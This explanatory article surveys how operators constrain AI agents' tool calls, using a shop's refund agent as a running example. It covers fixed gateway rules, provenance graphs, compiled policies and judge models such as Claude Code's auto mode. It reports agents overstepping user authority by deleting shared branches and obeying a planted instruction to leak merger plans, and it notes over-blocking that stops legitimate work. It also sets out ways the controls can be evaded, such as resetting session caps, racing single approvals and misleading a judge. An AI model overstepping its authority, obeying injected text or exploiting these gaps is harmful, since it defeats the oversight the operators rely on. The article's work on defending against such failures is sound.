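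Dogwood adds a `when temporal` condition, which searches the current session's recorded events. According to AWS's *Authoring temporal policies*, the gateway records a request event when it authorizes a call, a response event when the tool returns successfully, and an error event when a rule denies the call or the tool fails. One sample rule permits a transfer only to an account that a lookup returned within the last hour, which keeps the agent from paying an account number it made up. The shop could similarly require the agent to look up an order before refunding it.

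The same kind of condition can hold a call for approval. A sample rule in AWS's *Temporal policies* permits a share sale only if, within the past hour, an approval tool approved the sale of the same number of the same shares. The shop could permit refunds between $500 and $2,000 only if a supervisor has approved that order and amount. The gateway would refuse the $750 refund at first, but the agent could ask for approval and try again. The approval tool must get its answer from a person, or the agent could approve its own refunds.

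Dogwood can also add up amounts, but the result depends on whether a rule counts requests or responses. InfoQ's *AWS Open-Sources Dogwood, Extending Cedar to Govern Sequences of Agent Tool Calls* (2026) relays an example with a cap of $5,000, in which an agent sends three transfers of $2,000 before any of them has completed. A rule that adds up responses allows all three, for a total of $6,000, because there are no responses to count yet, while a rule that adds up requests denies the third.

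AWS's sample rule for one-time approvals appears to have a similar weakness. It permits a transfer if no other transfer has *completed* since the approval, so two transfers sent together could both use the same approval. Changing the rule to check for transfer requests instead of responses would not fix this, because the history includes the current request, which would block itself. AWS tells developers to wait until the approval is recorded before sending the transfer, but this doesn't prevent a second transfer from being sent at the same time.

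A larger limitation is that Dogwood's history covers only one session, and the caller supplies the session's identifier. AWS warns that a caller can reset a count by starting a new session. Suppose the shop caps refunds at $1,000 a day and opens a new session for each customer. If the agent refunds $400 to each of sixty customers, each session's total is only $400, so the cap never blocks a refund. To limit the total across customers, the shop needs to track it outside the session, for example in the refund service.

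Changing a temporal rule ends the active sessions, and each new session starts with an empty history, so an operator who tightens a spending cap during the day resets the running totals. No condition can cover more than the past 24 hours.

The history can cover more than calls to a gateway. Strands Box, an AWS sandbox that entered developer preview in October 2026, routes an agent's shell commands, Python code, tool calls and network traffic through four checkpoints that share one history. Help Net Security's *Strands Box* (2026) explains that a rule can block outgoing web requests after the agent has read a customer file with either a shell command or a Python script.

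All this requires more software that has to work correctly. Marc Brooker, an AWS engineer who wrote about the sandbox's design, said that more code means more chances for bugs, and that a bug could let an agent bypass the policy. Anderson's panel wanted to avoid this trade-off by keeping the monitor small enough to verify.

Temporal rules also can't be analysed as fully as plain Cedar policies. Automated reasoning tools can prove statements about a Cedar policy for every possible request, for example that no caller can refund more than $500. InfoQ reports that AWS made Dogwood a separate language because these tools don't support temporal conditions. An operator might therefore keep the most important limits in plain Cedar and use temporal rules only for limits that depend on history.

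AWS Greenlight, available in preview since December 2026, uses automated reasoning to check rules that a language model has drafted from a company's procedures and tool logs. According to Help Net Security's *AWS Greenlight uses math to stop AI agents from breaking company rules* (2026), before a team accepts a change, Greenlight flags conflicting rules and shows which recorded calls the change would block. These checks are useful because the drafts can contain errors. When Palumbo and colleagues had a language model translate an airline's policy five times, some versions blocked legitimate cancellations.

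Dogwood also lets a rule depend on Bedrock Guardrails, an AWS service that checks text for sensitive information, harmful content and prompt injection. In an AWS example, a rule permits a transfer only if the running total is below a cap, the request contains no account number and the caller is not in a blocked group. The rule combines these conditions in a fixed way, but the guardrail can misclassify the text, which can cause the rule to permit or block a transfer wrongly.

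### Rules about where data came from

A session history records the order of events, but not whether an earlier event influenced a later one. FORGE is designed to record that influence. It builds a graph that connects each message, tool call and tool result in a run to the earlier events it depends on. For instance, a model's reply depends on every message in its context.

Palumbo and colleagues write rules about this graph in Datalog, a language originally developed for querying databases. A Datalog rule can refer to itself, so it can follow a chain of influence of any length. Evaluation still always finishes and gives a single result. The shop's approval rule for large refunds might look like this:

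```
Deny(a)     :- Refund(a), Over500(a), not Approved(a).
Approved(e) :- SupervisorApproval(e).
Approved(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Approved(d).
```

The symbol `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The monitor denies a refund over $500 unless the refund counts as approved. An event counts as approved if it is a supervisor's approval or depends on one, directly or through other events. This rule is too permissive because one approval would cover every later refund in the conversation. A usable version would also compare the refund's order number and amount with those in the approval.

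Palumbo and colleagues call this kind of check a structural gate, because it tests whether a required event exists in the graph instead of judging what a text means. They demonstrated it on OpenClaw, the open-source agent that deleted Summer Yue's emails. In their scenario, an agent serving an outside client asks the project team's agent about an unreleased product. The monitor releases the answer only if the graph contains a vice-president's approval that leads to that answer. If the vice-president refuses or never replies, the client gets no project data, and the team's agent can't change that by rewording its answer.

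The approval still needs a reliable format. The gate checks the approval tool's result for the string "approved", which also appears in "not approved". A fixed yes-or-no field would be safer.

Structural gates can also require steps in a particular order. In another demonstration, a coding agent wrote a search feature with a flaw that let users inject database commands. The unit tests passed, and the agent tried to publish the code. FORGE blocked it because no successful security scan had followed the edit. The agent then ran the scanner, which found the flaw. The agent fixed the code, ran the scans again and published it. A scan run before the edit would not have satisfied the gate, nor would the agent's claim that the scan had passed. But the gate would have let the code through if the scanner had missed the flaw.

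A structural gate can't decide whether a message reveals something private, so the OpenClaw system used a second language model to check for that. When a manager asked whether a user named Alex was free, the first draft of the answer mentioned medical appointments and stress at work. The second model rejected it, and the next draft gave only the times. Palumbo and colleagues acknowledge that this check can miss a cleverly worded disclosure.

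### FORGE's test results

Palumbo and colleagues asked an agent to summarize a document that contained a planted instruction to email secret merger plans to an outsider. The agent, running on GPT-4.1-mini, sent the plans in all five trials, even though its prompt told it not to leak data. FORGE prevented the leak in all five trials under each of three sets of rules, and the agent still completed a harmless email task every time. One set blocked any external email that depended on both untrusted text and sensitive data. Five trials with a small model show that the mechanism can work, but they don't give a reliable failure rate.

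Because a model's reply depends on everything in its context, one untrusted document can make all of the agent's later actions count as tainted. A rule that blocks every tainted action would then stop much ordinary work. To measure how much, Palumbo and colleagues compared two kinds of rules on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office, banking, travel and messaging tasks with planted attacks. Information-flow rules block important actions once untrusted text is in the context. Provenance rules check whether the user asked for the action and where its target came from.

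GPT-4o attempted 97 ordinary tasks and 949 tasks under attack in each of five rounds. In the results below, the harness also repeated the user's request after each batch of tool results.

| Additional defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed without an attack | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| Tools chosen by a language model for each request | 3.1% | 73.4% | 69.5% |
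| Information-flow rules | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |
| Provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |

Provenance rules let the agent complete almost twice as many tasks as information-flow rules, with similar protection. The agent still failed about a quarter of the ordinary tasks it would have completed without them. Showing the agent only the tools chosen for each request stopped most of the successful attacks and lost about half as many tasks, so hiding tools can be a good choice where an attack success rate of 3% is tolerable. The study used one standard attack on a model from 2024, and the tradeoff between security and completed tasks could be different for a model that resists injections better on its own.

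AgentDojo counts some attacks as successful even if the monitor blocked the harmful calls. After Palumbo and colleagues corrected for this, the attack success rate under the provenance rules was 0.2%. In the remaining cases, the agent recommended the attacker's hotel in its final answer to the user, which the monitor could not block because no tool call was involved.

The provenance rules needed some care to write. If a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, the file's name comes from a list and not from the user, so FORGE works out which file on the list is largest and compares it with the agent's choice. But once the agent deletes that file and rereads the list, another file is the largest, and the rule would let the agent delete that one too. Palumbo and colleagues added a second rule that refuses a deletion if a different file was the largest on any list the agent has seen.

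The results for customer service are closer to the shop's situation. Three models (Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) handled 50 airline tasks and 114 retail tasks, four times each, with the written policy in their prompts. Adding FORGE raised the average success rate from 74.7% to 81.5% on the airline tasks and from 86.3% to 87.4% on the retail tasks. Gemini's success rate on the airline tasks fell from 82.5% to 81.0%.

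FORGE refused 246 calls in these tests, including 24 over the destination of a refund. Agents still succeeded in 160 of the 199 trials in which FORGE blocked a call. The benchmark mainly checks the final state of the database, so it can miss violations along the way. In 13 retail trials without FORGE, the agent got full marks even though it had violated the policy by looking up products before verifying the customer's identity.

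Agents can recover from a refusal partly because FORGE's messages include what is missing. Palumbo and colleagues also tested a group of agents that research drug side effects and must register for approval before querying a US drug-label database. The agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 trials without FORGE and none with it, and they answered all 15 questions correctly either way. The messages included instructions for blocked agents to register and keep trying until they succeeded, so the experiment tested the agents' ability to follow a procedure more than any supervisor's judgement.

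In the airline tests, checking the rules took less than a millisecond for the median decision, even with 32 agents running at once. Most of the delay in FORGE's slower tests came from agents retrying after a refusal.

### When a fact is missing or the check breaks

Default deny covers calls that no rule permits. An operator must also decide what happens if the policy engine crashes or the order database doesn't respond. If the gateway fails closed, it refuses the call. An attacker then can't bypass the check by overloading it, but an outage stops every refund. A gateway that fails open allows the call, so refunds continue during an outage but the limit isn't enforced.

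The choice can differ from tool to tool. Jin and colleagues list fail-closed execution among the safeguards for irreversible actions, such as deleting, sending or publishing. During an outage, the shop could let its agent read the public opening hours but block all refunds. Delaying a refund by an hour annoys a customer, but the shop may never recover a fraudulent payment.

A check can also fail open without crashing, because Datalog treats any fact it can't derive as false. If the monitor fails to record a supervisor's approval, a rule that denies large refunds without approval will refuse the call. But if the monitor fails to record that an email depends on untrusted text, a rule that denies such emails will allow it. When a fact is missing, rules that require evidence of safety therefore tend to fail closed, while rules that deny calls based on evidence of danger tend to fail open.

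Palumbo and colleagues reduce this risk by making the engine wait until it has received the full history behind an action. They also found that a rule that checks every destination of an outgoing message detects no violation when the destination field is empty, because there is nothing to check. Another rule refuses such calls when the content is tainted. AWS handles missing session histories similarly, by rejecting requests that have no session identifier if the policy includes a temporal rule.

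## How much do fixed rules catch in tests?

Fixed rules can err by allowing a harmful call (a false negative) or blocking a harmless one (a false positive). A gateway that refused every call would have no false negatives, but the agent couldn't use any tools, so researchers also measure whether the agent still finishes its work.

### Silent policy violations

Suppose the shop's refund service pays any well-formed request, and the $500 limit exists only in the agent's prompt. If the agent requests $750, the service pays it and reports success. The agent may then tell the customer that the refund went through, and the log shows no sign of failure. *Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) calls this a silent policy violation. It can happen only with a permissive tool, which checks a call's form but not whether the policy allows it.

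They studied such violations in the airline tasks of τ²-bench, a benchmark in which a language model plays the customer and the agent must follow a written policy while it books, changes and cancels flights. A run succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. An agent running on gpt-4o-mini, a cheap OpenAI model, tried each of 50 tasks five times and failed about 70% of the runs. In 78% of the failures, the database was wrong but no tool had raised an error. These failures may also include some runs in which the agent left out a change it should have made, because that too can leave the database wrong without raising an error.

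Running the agent again doesn't solve the problem, because the operator can't tell which runs went wrong. The agent succeeded in all five trials on only 8% of tasks.

### Four gates for an airline agent

Reddy and colleagues wrote four short checks, which they call gates. Each one looks at a proposed change and the current database, then allows the call or rejects it with a reason.

- The cancellation gate blocks a cancellation unless the booking qualifies under the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken.
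- The baggage gate blocks updates that charge wrongly for free bags or remove bags.
- The passenger gate blocks any change to the number of passengers.
- The reading gate blocks changes to a record that the agent has not looked up in the current session.

The gates make no model calls, change no data and fail open.

With the gates, the agent succeeded in 105 of 250 trials (42.0%), up from 74 (29.6%). The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from 4.0 to 21.2 percentage points. A second experiment with new random seeds and three times as many trials gave almost the same rise, from 30.8% to 43.1%. The share of tasks on which the agent succeeded all five times rose from 8% to 26%.

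In one task, the customer gives a false booking time to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The gate reads the booking time from the database. Agents with the gates handled the task correctly in all 16 trials, compared with at most one of 16 for agents without them.

A gate can affect a run only by rejecting a call, so Reddy and colleagues split the tasks by whether any gate had rejected a call in the gated runs.

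| Tasks | Number | Success without gates | Success with gates | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A gate fired | 26 | 13.8% | 33.1% | +19.2 |
| No gate fired | 24 | 46.7% | 51.7% | +5.0 |
| All | 50 | 29.6% | 42.0% | +12.4 |

The total is the average of the two groups, weighted by their size:

(26/50 × 19.2) + (24/50 × 5.0) ≈ 10.0 + 2.4 = 12.4

The gates can't have caused the 2.4 points from the second group, because they never intervened there. The confidence interval for that group runs from −5.0 to +14.2, so chance could explain its gain. Reddy and colleagues claim an effect only for the tasks where gates fired, which account for about 10 of the 12.4 points. The sorting may also slightly inflate the second group's gain, because tasks where the agent happened to behave well in all five gated trials triggered no gates and so were placed in that group.

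With GPT-5.2 as the agent, success rose from 61.2% to 71.6%. Reddy and colleagues did not replicate this result, and the confidence interval for the gain starts at just 0.4 points. The gates fired in 43 of the 250 trials, so the stronger model was still attempting forbidden changes. OpenAI has since superseded both models, most visibly with GPT-6 Astra (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, September 2026), so the size of the gain is a poor guide to how much the same gates would add today.

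The gates also had an advantage in this test, because their authors wrote them for the same tasks on which they measured them. Nor did they test whether a more forceful prompt would have worked as well. (It would hardly help with the false booking time, where the model knows the rule but has the wrong facts.)

As with FORGE, part of the gain may come from the reasons the gates give for refusing. *LEANGUARD* (Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues, 2026) tested this with different rules and five newer, mostly small Qwen models. When a refusal named the broken rule and included a hint, agents later met the missing requirement and completed 9.1% of the refused actions, compared with 5.5% after a bare refusal. Overall task success was 70.9% with reasons and 68.9% without them, a difference that could be chance, and 72.7% without any rules.

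### Gate precision

A gate's precision is the share of its blocks that are correct. Reddy and colleagues counted a block as correct if the benchmark's reference solution also avoided the blocked change. They pooled the blocks from several runs and included a fifth gate, for basic-economy tickets, that was not in the main set.

| Gate | Times fired | Correct blocks | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% |
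| Reading | 90 | 70 | 78% |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% |
| Passenger | 9 | 9 | 100% |

Nearly all the benefit came from the cancellation gate, the only one whose removal from the five-gate set lowered the success rate. The baggage gate was wrong 40 times out of 42, yet the four-gate set that contained it still produced the 12.4-point gain. An operator who looks only at overall success would not notice the problem. A deterministic rule repeats its mistake every time the same situation occurs, so one bad rule can block a whole class of customers.

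An agent may still fail its task after a gate correctly blocks an action. In one case, a gate repeatedly blocked the agent, which found no permitted alternative and failed all five trials.

### Tools that enforce their own rules

In τ²-bench's retail tasks, many tools already check calls against the policy. The cancellation tool, for example, raises an error if the order is no longer pending, so the agent learns of the problem and the database stays correct. Reddy and colleagues used these tasks as a negative control, because gates should make little difference there. With gates added, successes on eight tasks fell from 40 of 64 trials to 37. The drop is small enough to be due to chance, and most of it came from a bug that made a gate block corrected calls the tool would have accepted.

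Their other control was the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, which tests whether models call tools correctly. A gate never fired in 200 entries, yet the score was 51.0% with it and 52.5% without it, so results can drift by 1.5 points even when a gate does nothing.

The choice of tasks can raise the measured gain just as much. On eight airline tasks chosen because they had many silent violations, the gates added 30.0 points instead of 12.4.

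If the shop controls its refund service, it could put the $500 limit there instead of in a gateway. The limit would then also cover requests that don't come from the agent. A gateway rule is more useful when the tool belongs to someone else, or when the limit should apply to the agent but not to human staff.

### Compiling a written policy into rules

Reddy and colleagues wrote their gates by hand, which takes effort for a long policy. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that turns a written policy into rules for a gateway. The compiler uses a language model only while preparing the rules, in four steps.

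1. Ordinary code splits the policy into clauses.
2. A language model proposes rules for each clause. It has to choose each condition from a list that a person has prepared, such as "the ticket is basic economy", and name the tools to which the rule applies. The compiler repeats this step five times.
3. Ordinary code compares the proposals with the tools' published names and arguments, and repairs or rejects those that could not work. Proposals that recur in a majority of the five attempts survive.
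4. The compiler writes out the surviving rules, each with the policy sentence behind it.

The third step is static verification, which examines the rules without running them. It proved necessary because the model proposed some faulty rules. The retail policy requires the agent to authenticate customers first, and the model turned this into a rule that blocked every tool until the customer was authenticated, including the two tools used for authentication. A proposed airline rule would have required the customer's confirmation before the agent could check a flight's status.

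Static verification repaired or rejected 36.7% of the 79 proposed airline rules and 13.2% of the 53 proposed retail rules. After the compiler merged duplicates and dropped minority proposals, 10 airline rules and 5 retail rules remained. Yu and colleagues also did a separate run with all the checks off, which produced 14 airline rules and 5 retail rules. Of these, 8 airline rules and 3 retail rules could never have worked. A larger commercial model made some of the same errors.

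A rule can pass these checks and still be wrong. A telecom policy required the agent to check that a bill was overdue before requesting payment, but the compiler produced a rule that blocked payment requests for overdue bills. Yu and colleagues caught this by replaying recorded conversations through the rules. The faulty rule would have blocked 47 of the 49 payment requests in runs that had ended successfully.

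### What the compiled rules caught

Yu and colleagues tested the compiled rules on τ²-bench with gemma-4-26B, an open-weight model that a company can run on its own machines. They measured violations with a separate, hand-written set of rules, so that the compiled rules were not used to judge their own results.

| | Airline, no gateway | Airline, compiled rules | Retail, no gateway | Retail, compiled rules |
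|---|---|---|---|---|
| Changes that broke the policy | 234 of 353 (66.3%) | 3 of 116 (2.6%) | 188 of 611 (30.8%) | 40 of 582 (6.9%) |
| Tasks completed, single trial | 39.2% | 47.6% | 52.4% | 50.2% |

The violation rates without a gateway depend on how one reads the policy, which requires the customer's confirmation before a change. The checker required a new "yes" for each change. If one "yes" may cover several changes that the agent has announced, the airline rate drops from 66.3% to 36.8%, and the retail rate from 30.8% to 13.6%. The rules reduce violations a good deal on either reading.

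The separate checker also had the same error as the compiled rules. The policy prohibits changes to basic-economy flights but allows a cabin upgrade that keeps the same flights, and both sets of rules treated such upgrades as violations. In a replay of the recorded runs, the checker agreed with all 228 of the compiled rules' airline refusals. Yu and colleagues found the false refusals only when they compared a sample with the full policy.

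The gain in airline tasks completed could be due to chance when measured on a single trial, but not when the agent had to succeed in all of two, three or four trials. Caution also scores well on this benchmark. *PolicyGuard* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026) counts 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks as ones where the agent should refuse the customer's request, so an agent that never changed anything could in principle pass almost half. When Yu and colleagues put the same rules around another model, Llama-3.3-70B, it made only 28 changes in 250 runs, and its success rate rose from 22.8% to 46.8%. A business whose customers mostly make valid requests shouldn't expect such a gain.

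Blocking too much hurts a capable agent more. Kang and colleagues tested ToolGuard, a system that turns a policy into Python checks, on the same airline tasks. The checks can look up records but can't see the conversation, and 29 of the 43 requirements in the airline policy depend on the conversation or on earlier lookups. A task counted as passed only if the agent succeeded in all four trials. With ToolGuard, GPT-5.4 improved from 46% to 52%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 72% to 58%. On the tasks that required a change, Claude's score fell from 50.0% to 19.2%.

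Kang and colleagues were promoting a rival system, and FORGE, which also checks the customer's messages, raised the average airline score of strong models. So the problem seems to be the information available to ToolGuard's checks rather than fixed rules as such.

### Compiled rules, hand-written rules and a model as judge

Yu and colleagues also compared their ten compiled airline rules with 16 hand-written rules and with a language model that read the conversation and judged each proposed change. The hand-written rules are separate from Reddy and colleagues' four gates.

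| Control | Success in a single trial | Success in all five trials | Extra model calls in 250 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compiled rules | 47.6% | 32.0% | 0 |
| Hand-written rules | 42.8% | 28.0% | 0 |
| Language model | 47.2% | 38.0% | 347 |

In single trials, the compiled rules did significantly better than the hand-written ones, but none of the other differences from the compiled rules was significant. With only 50 tasks, the test could easily have missed a moderate difference. The difference in speed was clear. A rule decision took about three millionths of a second, while the judging model made the average run 74% longer. When a locally run model was the judge instead, the rate of success in all five trials fell to 16.0%, significantly below that of the compiled rules.

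Yu and colleagues work for a company that has not released the compiler, so outsiders can't repeat the compilation. They did publish the rules, so outsiders can inspect what the gateway enforced.

### The cost of blocking injected instructions

Yu and colleagues wrote a one-page policy for each of four areas in AgentDojo, the benchmark of tasks with planted attacks, and compiled each policy. The central rule was that the agent may send to, share with or pay only targets the user has named. In banking, it may also pay anyone already in the account's transaction history.

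| Area | Successful attacks, without → with rules | Ordinary tasks completed, without → with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 46.5% → 0.0% | 79.2% → 70.8% |
| Travel | 10.0% → 3.6% | 75.0% → 70.0% |
| Office work | 7.3% → 0.0% | 87.5% → 65.0% |
| Team messaging | 70.5% → 0.0% | 90.5% → 14.3% |

In team messaging, a normal request might be to summarize an article that Bob posted and send it to the team. The agent finds the article's address in a message, which is also where it would find an attacker's address. A rule that checks only whether the user named the target blocks both, because the user named neither.

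The benchmark recorded no successful attacks in banking, but in 8 of 288 attacks the agent responded to the planted instruction by paying someone already in the transaction history. The benchmark didn't count these as successes for the attacker, though the user still lost money on payments nobody had asked for.

### Attacks that researchers pick themselves

Other fixed rules look for dangerous text rather than policy violations. AEGIS, the gateway that can hold a call for review, searches a call's arguments for 22 patterns, such as commands slipped into a database query or paths to password files. It stopped all 48 attacks that Yuan and colleagues selected to test it. These included 11 database attacks, 11 prompt injections, 8 attempts to run system commands and 3 attacks that hid harmful text deep inside nested arguments.

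On 500 harmless calls, AEGIS raised six false alarms (1.2%). All six were ordinary database queries containing "OR", which also appears in a common attack. AEGIS added a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds, and the delay was no more than 23.1 milliseconds for 99% of calls. Models often take one to thirty seconds to respond, so users would hardly notice the delay.

A curated suite like this shows that the gateway intercepts calls and that its patterns match the techniques they target. It can also check that an update hasn't broken anything. But it can't measure the share of real attacks that the gateway would stop, because Yuan and colleagues took their attacks from documented techniques, which are the ones a developer would write patterns for. Even if the 48 had been a random sample of all attacks, the true miss rate could be as high as about 6%. A real attacker who fails once can also try something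 else.

False positives add up over a task. If an agent makes 50 calls and each has an independent 1.2% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.988⁵⁰, or about 45%. In practice the errors cluster, so an agent that writes database queries all day could trigger many more false alarms, while the refund agent might trigger none.

A block rate means little without the false-positive rate. *Parallax* (2026) reports tests of a layered checker in two configurations. The default configuration blocked 277 of 280 attacks and none of 50 legitimate calls. The strictest blocked all 280 attacks but also 36% of the legitimate calls.

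High scores on one suite may not carry over to another, though the direct evidence for this comes from small trained classifiers rather than fixed rules. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen detectors of prompt injection. At a false-positive rate of 1%, PIGuard caught 95.1% of the attacks in a benchmark whose format had appeared in its training data, but only 2.1% of those in AgentDojo. At its default setting, it also flagged a harmless tool result that read "Password updated." False-positive rates were more consistent, and a detector that raised many false alarms on one agent benchmark tended to do so on the other.

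### When fixed rules pay

Fixed rules need structured calls, in which the facts that matter have their own fields. A gateway can compare a refund's amount with 500, but it often can't work out what a system command will do. Sankar and colleagues' monitor blocked tools whose effects it could not determine, including general command lines. Calls to these tools made up 13% of the calls it stopped during attacks in one benchmark.

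The tools also have to be permissive, or the rule only repeats a check the tool already makes. The gateway must be able to check the rule using only the call and the recorded state. The compiled policy in *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) leaves out clauses such as "use tools only as needed", because no formal condition could determine whether they were followed.

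A rule is useful only if legitimate work rarely involves the actions it forbids. Sankar and colleagues let agents in seven areas read data but not change it. The success rate of direct attacks fell from 57.9% to 5.9%, but the share of ordinary tasks completed also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%. In the telecom area, where ordinary tasks rarely required changes, task completion stayed at about 75% while the success rate of direct attacks fell from 55.1% to 2.4%.

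The shop's $500 limit meets all of these conditions as long as the refund service doesn't enforce its own limit. The amount is a field in the call, and most refunds are under $500. A policy of refunding only "reasonable complaints" also applies to a structured call to a permissive tool, but no field in the call or the order record records whether a complaint is reasonable.

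## Who should decide the calls that rules cannot?

Suppose a customer writes to the shop, "My last two orders were a mess, please sort it out." The agent looks up the orders, which cost $180 and $240, and proposes to refund both in full. Each refund is under $500 and goes back to the original card, so the fixed rules permit both. But whether the refunds are right depends on what the customer meant, and they may only have wanted a replacement for one broken cup.

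An operator can send a call that the rules can't decide to a person, who accepts or rejects it at an approval gate, or to a judge model, which reads the call together with the conversation and returns a verdict. A person usually knows more about the business and may have the authority to make an exception, but is slow and loses concentration. A judge model answers within seconds, and its performance doesn't drop as it checks more calls. But it can misread a request, and an attacker can try to mislead it.

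Most of the evidence comes from coding agents, which raise this problem many times an hour. Anthropic's March 2026 engineering article *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives an example adapted from the company's incident log. A user asked an agent to "clean up old branches" (separate lines of work on the same code). The agent listed the branches on the shared server and issued a command to delete those that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own computer. A rule against deleting shared branches would have prevented this, but it would also have blocked every cleanup of shared branches that a user did want.

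### How auto mode reaches a decision

In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before it runs most commands or edits a file. Auto mode passes most of these decisions to a judge model, which Anthropic calls a classifier. Anthropic's documentation page *Permission modes* lists auto mode as the default for interactive sessions in the terminal and VS Code.

A proposed call goes through the following steps until one of them settles it.

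1. Fixed rules come first. According to Anthropic, a user's deny rules still block a call and explicit "ask" rules still bring up a prompt for a person. Allow rules then let through tools that can't change anything, such as file search, along with any narrow exceptions the user has added. Auto mode sets aside allow rules that are broad enough to permit arbitrary code.
2. Edits to files inside the project go ahead without the judge, because the user can review them through version control.
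3. Everything else goes to the judge's first stage, including shell commands, web requests and calls to outside services. The judge gives a single yes-or-no answer without reasoning, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking. If it doesn't flag the call, the call runs.
4. A flagged call goes to the second stage, where the judge receives the same input but has to reason before it answers. This verdict is final.
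5. If the judge blocks the call, the harness returns the reason to the agent, with an instruction to find a safer approach and not to work around the block. After repeated refusals, a person takes over.

Using two stages saves money because most calls never need the slow one. The stages also share all their input except the final instruction, so the second can reuse almost all of the processing from the first.

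The judge's instructions consist of a fixed template and three parts the customer can edit: what counts as trusted, what to block and what to exempt. By default, only the code repository the user is working in counts as trusted. More than twenty block rules cover actions such as deleting cloud storage, disabling logs, searching for passwords and changing production systems.

Under the template, anything the agent chooses on its own also counts as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. "Can we fix this?" counts as a question, not permission to make changes. By the same standard, "please sort it out" would not authorize two full refunds.

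### What the judge gets to read

The judge receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. The harness removes all of the agent's prose and all tool results.

Anthropic removes the agent's prose so that it can't persuade the judge. An agent trying to finish its task might write that the user has implicitly approved a deletion, or that a branch is certainly its own, and the judge might accept the claim. Removing the tool results protects the judge against prompt injection, since planted instructions usually arrive in a file or web page. If a file contains an instruction to send the project's passwords to a web address for "validation", the judge never receives the file. It does receive the call that sends the passwords, which the user didn't ask for.

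Anthropic also tested changing what information the judge received. When the judge received the agent's messages and the tool results, it did worse on a set of real cases in which an agent had overstepped. When it received only the tool calls, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked things that users had plainly requested.

The chosen design makes it hard for the judge to tell where a value came from. If the agent cancels a job called "abc123" and the user never named it, the judge can't tell whether the agent found the name in a listing or made it up. The FORGE monitor keeps a record that could show which happened, but it has to process the tool results to keep that record.

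The agent still reads the tool results, so a separate probe scans them first and adds a warning if they seem to contain planted instructions. An attacker has to get past the probe, sway the agent, and make it propose a call that the judge accepts without having read the attacker's text.

Delegation creates a further problem because a subagent gets its task from the main agent, and a judge that treated this task as the user's message would find every step authorized. Auto mode therefore runs the judge when the main agent hands over the task, while the judge can still compare it with the user's request. Auto mode runs the judge again when the subagent returns its results, but this second check only adds a warning.

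By August 2026 Anthropic had given the judge more facts, such as whether a repository is public and whether it contains unsaved work that a command could destroy. *Red-teaming auto mode* (2026), an account of a testing campaign by the British AI safety company Apollo Research, lists what to show a judge as an open problem. A judge given too little context can miss important details, but too much adds cost and delay and creates more opportunities for planted text to influence the decision.

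### How often auto mode is wrong

Anthropic measured the judge's errors on 10,000 real calls from its employees' sessions, 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data to outsiders, and 52 real "overeager" actions, in which the agent was trying to help but went beyond what the user had authorized.

| | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
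| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage cuts the false positives in 10,000 calls from about 850 to about 40, but it also more than doubles the share of dangerous actions that get through. That may be a good trade for a programmer who makes hundreds of calls a day. A shop whose agent pays thirty refunds a day might prefer the first stage alone, since at the same error rate it would delay only two or three harmless ones.

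The 17% comes from about nine misses out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. Anthropic collected these cases from sessions where an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards. The sample therefore excludes overeager actions that nobody noticed, which a judge might find harder to catch too.

In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the judge identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. In one case, a user had said "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes), and the judge treated this as permission to overwrite the shared history. In other cases, the user had approved one similar action earlier. The shop's judge would make the same mistake if it allowed a $400 refund because the customer had mentioned that a colleague refunded something last week. Anthropic tried rewording the judge's instructions,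 but every change did more harm than good.

Anthropic concludes that auto mode is much better for people who had turned off permission prompts, but arguably worse for people who read every prompt carefully.

### Judges from OpenAI and Google

OpenAI uses a judge in a narrower role. Its coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, where it can read files, edit certain folders and run local commands without asking. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes the judge, a second Codex agent that reviews only actions that need to leave the sandbox. In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions at OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside. The judge approved 713 of the other 720 and refused 7. After those refusals, the coding agent found a safer way in 4 cases and stopped to ask the user in 3.

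The judge approved 99.1% of a sample of requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI compared its answers with requests that users had approved, so the figure mostly shows that the judge rarely interrupts people, and is little evidence of whether those people were right to approve. On synthetic cases of overeager behaviour, the judge refused 90.3% of the harmful actions. It also refused 99.3% of actions prompted by injected instructions to run an attacker's code, steal secrets or upload data. The refusal rate for injected instructions fell to 90.2% when the test included deletions and tampering, though researchers often agreed that the actions the judge let through were not serious.

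Trębacz and colleagues warn that testers misled the judge into approving commands. They also don't expect it to stop a model hiding its intentions, because such a model could make a request look harmless or do damage inside the sandbox.

Google's version is closer to the shop's needs. Its semantic governance policies, in preview as of November 2026, apply two checks to each proposed call, and the call must pass both. One compares the call with what the user asked for, and the other compares it with rules the company has written in plain English. In an example from Google Cloud, a rule forbids automatic refunds of more than $75, and a customer asks for a refund on an $89 order. The refund passes the first check because it matches the request, but the second check blocks it.

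The second check matters because a customer-service agent's user has no authority over the company's money. A programmer who tells Claude Code to delete a branch can usually authorize the deletion, but a customer's request needs the shop's approval.

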